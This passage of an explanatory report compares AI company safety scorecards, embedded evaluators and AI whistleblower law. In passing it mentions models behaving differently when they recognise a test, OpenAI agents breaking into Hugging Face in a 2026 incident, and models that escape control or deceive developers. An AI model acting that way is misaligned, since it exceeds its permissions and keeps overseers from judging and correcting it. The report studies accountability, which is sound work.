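| AI-specific rules | 4 | 7.5 | 10 for protecting reports of safety framework breaches, 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies |

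The average of the five groups is 4.7 out of 10, the fourth-highest result. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0, though Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions, and a zero could mean either that a company has no policy or that it keeps its policy private.

Reviewers then graded the domain without a formula, after seeing the 4.7 alongside the evidence on the other three indicators. Meta is an ordinary for-profit company, with no special legal duty to put safety first. It had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that barred a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a present or former employee to criticise the company. The reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but that its conduct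 undermined it. Their grades for the domain averaged a D+.

Evidence other than the policy scores can make a large difference to a company's grade. Google's policy scored almost the same as Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind got a C− for the domain and Anthropic got a B. Anthropic has an independent trust that can appoint a majority of its board, and the institute found no recent public reports of retaliation at the company. Google had faced several retaliation claims from former employees, though it disputed some of them and a tribunal judge had dismissed one.

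A better whistleblowing policy would do little for Meta's overall grade. Even if reviewers responded by raising Meta's governance score a full point, roughly from a D+ to a C+, its overall grade would still be a D+. Governance is one of six domains, so the overall score would rise by a sixth of a point, from 1.32 to 1.49.

### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI examines only safety frameworks, but in far more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. The researchers ignored model cards, research papers and anything a company might do in private. An earlier SaferAI assessment had counted all public documents, but the researchers decided that this favoured large companies that publish a lot, and that a research paper might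 describe a practice the company had since dropped.

They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion, for example, requires the company to state the greatest risk it would accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for cyberattacks. The criteria cover four dimensions:

- identifying risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet
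- analysing them and setting thresholds
- treating them with safeguards
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it sets out a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Stelling and colleagues used their own judgment of importance to weight the criteria within each dimension, then gave the four dimensions equal weight.

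One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the researchers published a quotation and a reason for every score, so a company that thinks it was scored unfairly can dispute a particular score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
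|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
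| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third, ahead of much larger rivals, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so newer scores may differ from these.

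None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer, a standard position in banks.

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues calculate this "peer ceiling" by taking the highest mark any company earned on each criterion and combining those marks with the usual weights. (Their summary gives 51%, because it puts the ceiling for risk analysis at 28% where their full results have 39%.) The ceiling helps answer companies that call the criteria unrealistic, since at least one company has already put each of these practices in writing. Companies could gain the most by copying each other on governance, where the median is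 20% and the ceiling is 75%. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices of twelve companies score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well yet.

The 54% doesn't show that every company could easily reach that level, because a promise that suits a small company with one product may be much harder for a large one to keep.

SaferAI's percentages look much harsher than the Future of Life Institute's letter grades, but the two use different scales. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's list of indicators and draws on its evidence, but the institute's reviewers do the grading. They gave Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+, whereas SaferAI gave them 34% and 33%. The results may differ partly because the institute assessed newer frameworks. SaferAI also reserves 100% for an exemplary version of what older, more dangerous industries do, and its researchers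 say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The companies' rankings are more comparable. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they differ on third place. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, nearly a tie, while the institute's reviewers gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and marked DeepMind down for vague phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Because the two scorecards share evidence, their agreement on the top two is less informative than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

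### Scoring disclosure and kept promises

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, the model's properties and risks, and how people use it after release. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses the required information, whatever that information reveals, so alarming test results can earn the same point as reassuring ones. The average score was about 40.

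Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Much of this is only loosely connected to catastrophic risk, which helps explain how IBM could rank first in this index without appearing in the other two.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that eventually signed the eight White House commitments of 2023. It uses a detailed rubric based on those commitments and only information the companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

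Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, so a company with good security could still score zero. Companies also have a reasonable excuse for not describing their defences to potential thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check does little for accountability, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

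The Future of Life Institute instead left spending on securing model weights out of the Index, because companies rarely disclose it. Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company with excellent but secret security looks the same as one that has done nothing. The Index doesn't grade either company on this spending, so it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart either.

### Smaller trackers and tests of the models

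Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch graded companies on what they were doing to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, and a companion site that examined companies' claims about the safety of their models stopped two weeks earlier. Without updates, the scores go out of date quickly because companies release new models and rewrite their policies several times a year. Stelling and colleagues cite its overall scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, a much wider gap than in their own results. They attribute the difference to AI Lab Watch's broader evidence, which included safety research and model cards. The AI Safety Index took over the project's list of companies' safety research and added newer work.

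Trackers of the Seoul commitments mostly check only whether a company has published a safety framework. METR keeps the index of frameworks described earlier. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their contents, such as when a company will test a model and when it would halt development, but gives no scores. METR listed six signatories without a framework. Two of them, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline they had accepted.

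A yes-or-no tracker is harder to dispute than a letter grade because anyone can check whether the document exists, but it treats a detailed framework and a vague one alike. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks either. They had never signed the Seoul commitments, so they had broken no promise for a tracker to record, but they still lose marks in the Index.

Other watchdogs test the models themselves, as the AI security company Gray Swan does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced a similar project that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards. The AI Safety Index combines some test results, including two sets of benchmarks from Stanford, with evidence about incidents and military contracts.

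Tests of this kind need much less cooperation from the company, since anyone with access to a model can try to make it misbehave. They can also show when a product lacks the strong safeguards that the company's policy promises, but not how the company uses a model internally before release, how well it guards the weights, or what happens to employees who object.

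## Do the grades measure safety?

A company can earn a good grade by being careful or by describing its care well. Raters have trouble telling the two apart because most of their evidence comes from what companies publish. If grades depend mainly on paperwork, a company that fears a bad grade will improve its paperwork first.

### Documents and conduct

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims for the AI Safety Index and has to assume official reports are truthful. SaferAI, which scores only written safety frameworks, depends even more on what companies write. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers use xAI to show what such scores can miss. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of the framework had included specific danger thresholds, and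 Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out, so anyone reading only that version would find no threshold that Grok 4 had exceeded.

SaferAI also checks whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is any good. A company can get credit for a threshold so high that it would miss a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

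Scorecards can also underrate companies that are careful but say little. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of the 13 companies in their transparency index described their protections, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two studies cover different sets of companies, but some of the earlier zeros probably reflected silence rather than weak security.

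SaferAI's researchers reply that outsiders should be able to rely on a company's framework, so one that describes poor risk management deserves a low score whatever the company does in private. This is a good reason to treat the scores as a measure of accountability, since nobody can hold a company to a promise it never made public, but a weaker reason to treat them as a measure of safety.

The AI Safety Index has more evidence about conduct, including incidents and test results. But one reviewer called its Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that the domain probably understates the harm. For example, benchmarks provide little evidence about suicides linked to chatbots or about users who stop thinking for themselves.

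Nobody can yet test how well safety grades track the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare the grades with. Credit ratings do have such a record, so an analyst can check whether low-rated borrowers default more often. A C+ may well indicate a safer company than an F, but that is the judgment of experts, and nobody has measured the relationship.

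### Discretion, effort and bias

The AI Safety Index's reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute admits that this can make the grades less consistent. They also treated missing evidence differently. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

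Fixed weights would help, but somebody still has to choose them, and SaferAI's researchers chose theirs by judgment too. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for disagreement. In the transparency index, two people independently scored each of 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4%. Had they answered at random, but said "yes" about as often, they would have agreed only a little over half the time. But the index achieves this consistency by asking an easier question, since seeing whether a company disclosed a safety test takes much less judgment than deciding whether the test was any good.

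Almost any way of weighting the AI Safety Index's six domains would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in that order. Anthropic's letter grades match or beat OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's match or beat DeepMind's, and DeepMind's beat Meta's. The order of the lower-ranked companies is less secure. Going by the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms made up roughly 40% of the total instead of a sixth. Reviewers' choices within each domain could affect the ranking more than the weights do, but readers can't check those choices because the individual grades are confidential. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

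A more serious problem is that the grades partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the transparency index and averaged 54 points out of 100. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, which averaged 25. Part of the gap arose because the companies that took part were more open anyway. They averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, on six indicators that anyone could check without the company's help, such as whether it had released the model's weights. Because this gap is much smaller, the rest of the overall gap probably came largely from information that only the companies could supply. Companies could also respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

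Rewarding companies for the effort to disclose more is arguably fair in a transparency index, since disclosing more makes a company more transparent. It is harder to defend in a safety grade. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its AI Safety Index. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer questions, but answering also earns credit directly. If reviewers weighted all the Information Sharing indicators equally, a reply could add up to about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. Z.ai replied and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

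Graders also have their own policy goals. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it gives companies credit for endorsing a later statement against building superintelligence. A company that considers such a ban unwise therefore loses marks for its opinion. The effect is too small to explain the gaps between the leaders and the companies that failed, but it gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the grades altogether.

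Funding could also bias the grades, although the results show little sign of it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI got an F. The transparency index's researchers disclose their ties to AI companies. One co-founded an AI cloud company, another had worked at Meta, and a third took a job at Google after the team had finalized the scores. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it rated, which it ranked third.

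Graders who know the field and have no ties to it would be hard to find. Letting companies pay for their own assessments creates a different conflict of interest, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for offering money to outside testers. The best protection against such conflicts is probably to publish, as SaferAI does, enough evidence for a sceptical reader to redo the scoring.

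### Comparing two scorecards

If grades mostly reflected the graders' preferences, different graders would rank the same companies in different orders. Eight companies appear in both the 2026 AI Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index, which allows a rough test.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Rank | Transparency index, 2025 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
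| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n companies and a difference in rank of d for each,

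ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. Two random orderings of eight companies would agree this closely only one or two times in a hundred.

The scores for Alibaba and DeepSeek are calculated from figures that Wan and colleagues report. The two companies averaged 29 and differed on 12 indicators, nine in DeepSeek's favour and three in Alibaba's. That gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, which fits the published average for all 13 companies. One passage in the study ranks Meta eighth overall, which would place it ahead of DeepSeek. If that is right, ρ rises to 0.86.

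Two separate teams, using different methods and evidence gathered about a year apart, put these companies in a similar order, so one team's prejudices are unlikely to explain the result. But both teams could still be wrong about safety, because they rely on much of the same material. Both give credit for publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, a description of how the model should behave and a whistleblowing policy, so a company that publishes a lot will do well on both scorecards whether or not it is safe.

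Much of the agreement also comes from the gap between the large American companies and the rest. Among the bottom four in the AI Safety Index, the correlation between the two rankings is zero, though four companies are too few to show much. The main reason is DeepSeek, which discloses a fair amount about how it built its model but very little about how it monitors the model's use, so it does much better on transparency than on safety.

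Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are a useful comparison because investors have used them for much longer. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six major ESG raters and found that the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54, ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. The same calculation for the eight AI companies, also using scores rather than ranks, gives 0.84.

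That doesn't make AI scorecards more reliable than ESG ratings. Berg and his co-authors compared hundreds of companies, many of them similar, whereas the AI comparison includes just eight that differ greatly in how much they publish. Two graders can more easily agree that Anthropic discloses more than Mistral than agree on the order of fifty ordinary manufacturers.

Berg and his co-authors attributed 56% of the disagreement between raters to measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different things and only 6% to using different weights. If AI scorecards follow the same pattern, debating how much each domain should count would resolve little of the disagreement, and graders should put more work into defining terms such as "independent safety test". Berg and his co-authors also found that a rater's overall impression of a company seemed to influence the marks it gave that company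 in particular categories. The AI Safety Index's reviewers know which company they are grading, so their opinion of Anthropic or xAI could affect their grades in the same way.

### What happens when companies work on their grades

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes how American law schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Espeland and Sauder use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. The schools gave more weight to applicants' test scores, which the rankings counted, and spent more on scholarships for high scorers. Some moved students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the rankings left out. Some gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which improved the employment figures. Schools also sent brochures to the academics who filled in the magazine's reputation survey.

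Some of these changes helped students. A school that expanded its careers office to raise its employment rate may have found jobs for people who needed them. The temporary jobs also raised the rate, but with much less benefit to anyone.

An AI company could raise its SaferAI score by replacing "we may consider" with "we will", or by copying passages from better-scoring frameworks. Moving staff from protecting model weights, which the AI Safety Index doesn't grade, to writing policies, which it does, would raise the company's grade on that index but make the company less safe.

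The transparency index provides a mild example of companies learning what graders want. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM, the top scorer, copied their format in almost every answer. But IBM also supplied real information, including an estimate that its model had cost about $10 million. Only one other company disclosed a comparable figure. Other companies learned to give longer explanations for not disclosing information. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information to explain why it disclosed nothing on 27 of the 100 indicators.

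Critics call it safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company uses safety claims to look better than its conduct justifies. One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers applied the idea to companies that market their products as safer than rivals' when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A scorecard can make this worse by letting the top-ranked company advertise its rank. The Index's absolute grades offer some protection, since Anthropic can say it came first but would also have to explain its D+ for Existential Safety.

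Graders can limit reactivity by choosing indicators that are hard to fake. A company can write a whistleblowing policy in a week, but to publish a controlled trial of whether its model helps novices do something dangerous, it has to recruit people, run the trial and open its method to outside criticism. Copying a rival's firm promises is also riskier than when every commitment was voluntary, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

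### Who checks the watchdogs?

Watchdogs make mistakes too, and their mistakes may harm the companies they criticise. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Grant and Keohane recount that Greenpeace alleged the buoy contained 5,000 tons of oil, vastly more than Shell had estimated. The huge media campaign that followed badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that its figure was far too high, and an independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. Shell had already abandoned the plan by the time Greenpeace apologised.

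Nobody had delegated power to Greenpeace, so nobody could dismiss its leaders on the public's behalf. Grant and Keohane argue that campaign groups answer mainly to their donors, to other groups and to their own reputations. Journalists and supporters stop listening to a group that raises too many false alarms. Grant and Keohane expect this check to work reasonably well while a group is weak and needs to be believed, but less well once its credibility can survive false claims.

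AI watchdogs face similar pressure. If a scorecard gave a famous company a badly wrong rating, every other company would have an excuse to ignore it. The transparency index reduces this risk by showing companies their scores before publication and giving them time to object. This catches errors, but it also lets companies argue for higher scores.

A watchdog that handles companies' secrets can also do harm by failing to protect them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. After investigating with its security consultants, METR concluded that nobody had obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.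 Outsiders have to rely on METR's own account for much of this, just as the AI Safety Index has to rely on companies' accounts of their safety testing.

### Would inside access solve the problem?

If grades are unreliable because graders can't see inside companies, one remedy is to give graders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because the company may have been using it internally for months. Much of the risk also depends on how staff monitor the model and respond to warning signs, and models may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, well before any final test could have caught the problem. Apollo had an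 interest in this conclusion because it was becoming an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't undermine its point about timing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and Anthropic said they should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees also received company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

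The new terms gave METR more freedom to publish, because Anthropic gave up its veto over reviews and can now require only narrow redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the previous terms let Anthropic veto a review or redact any part of it. They based that review entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic redacted nothing and their conclusions stayed the same, but a veto may influence reviewers who know about it even if the company never uses it.

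Redactions will still limit what readers can check. If Anthropic removes evidence because it would help attackers or competitors, readers have to trust METR's conclusion instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

Embedded evaluators can't easily replace scorecards. They produce detailed findings about one company, under terms that company accepted, so a recruit or customer can't use the findings to compare companies. Their access also depends on companies volunteering, and Anthropic already had the highest score in the AI Safety Index. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's emailed survey, so they seem unlikely to admit an embedded evaluator.

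## What do whistleblowers add, and what happens to them?

Embedded evaluators can work only at companies that let them in. But every AI company has employees, including the companies that ignore surveys, and some employees already have the access an evaluator would have to negotiate for. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it.

Insiders know how a company ran its safety tests, which a model card may not reveal. US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI about a newspaper investigation in which employees said the company had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet its own launch date. Insiders also know which objections their managers overruled. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel on severe risks. Outsiders can read that rule but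 need an insider to tell them whether leaders have used it.

Outsiders know least about models that a company keeps for its own use. They can't test these models, and California's SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others. If an internal model behaves dangerously, the public may have no way to find out except from staff.

Whistleblowers therefore raise p, the chance of exposure, for breaches that leave no public trace. Their reports come much less regularly than scorecards, because somebody has to know about the problem and accept the risk of reporting it. Insiders may see only part of what happened or have a grievance against a manager, and outsiders often can't check the story because the evidence is confidential.

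### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Willison (2024) reproduced the main passage. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI staff often expected to receive most of their pay as equity, so some stood to lose millions of dollars.

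Former employees then gave Piper hundreds of pages of documents, and she published a second story on 22 May. One letter told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back and reminded them that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Most of the employees gave in.

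After one man refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity. It told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales that let staff of a private company turn their shares into cash. He would have kept his shares but had no obvious way to sell them, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

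Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised the day after the first story. He said OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause. But the documents in the second story included incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that held OpenAI's equity. These papers gave OpenAI several ways to cancel a former employee's equity, including "sole and absolute discretion" over the holdings of anyone it fired. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline.

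Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On the day of the second story, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that OpenAI notified former staff of the release on 23 May, six days after the first story.

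Publicity very likely made OpenAI change the contracts sooner and go further than it otherwise would have. Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI might eventually have fixed it anyway. But by his own account the clause dated from 2019, and OpenAI was still pressing people to sign within a week that spring. OpenAI also conceded more as the coverage continued. After the first story, Altman promised to leave people's equity alone, said OpenAI was already fixing its exit papers, and offered to fix the old agreements of former employees who contacted him. Only around the time Piper published the documents did OpenAI release most former staff from the ban on criticism without their having to ask.

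Conditions favoured publicity in this case, though. If OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, as it said, it lost little by giving up the power to do so. The people it had threatened were also its own staff, whom it could not easily replace, and Piper's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. The exit agreements are closer to fraud than to pollution in the earlier comparison, because they harmed people the company needed to keep dealing with. The case is much weaker evidence that bad press would make a company delay a profitable model to protect strangers.

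OpenAI also kept some power over former staff. It said that former employees had been able to sell in past tender offers and that it didn't expect this to change, but it didn't promise that critics could always take part.

### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

Twelve days after OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism by former staff, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The six who signed anonymously were the four who still worked at OpenAI and two who had left it, so lifting the ban had evidently not made everyone feel safe.

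Their central argument was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements meanwhile stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay
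- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last principle is the most demanding for companies, since confidential information about a dangerous model could help rivals or attackers. The signatories partly accepted this concern, agreeing that staff should first use a company's anonymous process if it had set up an adequate one. Until a company had one, they wanted its staff to remain free to go to the public.

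Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for giving few details of what the companies had done wrong. The signatories could reply that the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about kept them from saying more. But the criticism is still partly fair, because readers learned that insiders were worried but didn't learn enough to judge whether they were right.

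In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers took a more conventional legal route by filing a separate complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. A letter to its chair on 1 July urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. This largely avoided the problem raised in the open letter, because the whistleblowers only had to show that OpenAI's contracts were illegal, not that any of its AI practices were.

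The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

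### Whom the law protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly answers the complaint that whistleblower law protected only reports of illegal activity. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

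A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. It would probably also exclude an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else.

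The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's rules on AI safety, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a danger counts even if the company has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count.

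Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the company punishes them for reporting, they can sue. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other employees into silence.

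Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them.

California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside SB 53's covered group. It protects reports of lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 contains similar protections for covered employees.

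There is still no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. The bill would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and would entitle those who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley's office later announced that 22 groups supported it, but the bill tracker Legisletter's page *S. 1792* showed no further action by 5 June 2026.

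The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or to an authority, and in November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports about AI companies. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

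| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
| California's general law | Employees | Breaches of the law | Authorities and people inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI workers | AI security vulnerabilities and "AI violations" | Congress, Justice Department, superiors |
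| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the press |

Suppose a contractor who tests models learns that an AI company is letting its newest model run large parts of its internal computer systems with almost no monitoring. The practice is legal, but she thinks it is dangerous and tells a journalist. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she isn't an employee and journalists aren't among the recipients it covers. The federal bill wouldn't protect a disclosure to the press either. In Europe, contractors can be protected, and in some circumstances so can disclosures to journalists, but she would need to be reporting a breach of EU law.

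A safety employee at the same company who took the same evidence to California's attorney general would have a good claim to protection under SB 53 if the danger was serious enough, but the law would not protect the employee for calling the journalist instead.

Steering whistleblowers towards officials has advantages, because a regulator can investigate a claim without publishing details that would help an attacker or damaging a company's reputation over a mistake. But if the reported practice is lawful, the attorney general may have no penalty to impose, and public criticism may be the only way to make the company stop. The law therefore protects whistleblowers least in the cases where reputational accountability is most needed.

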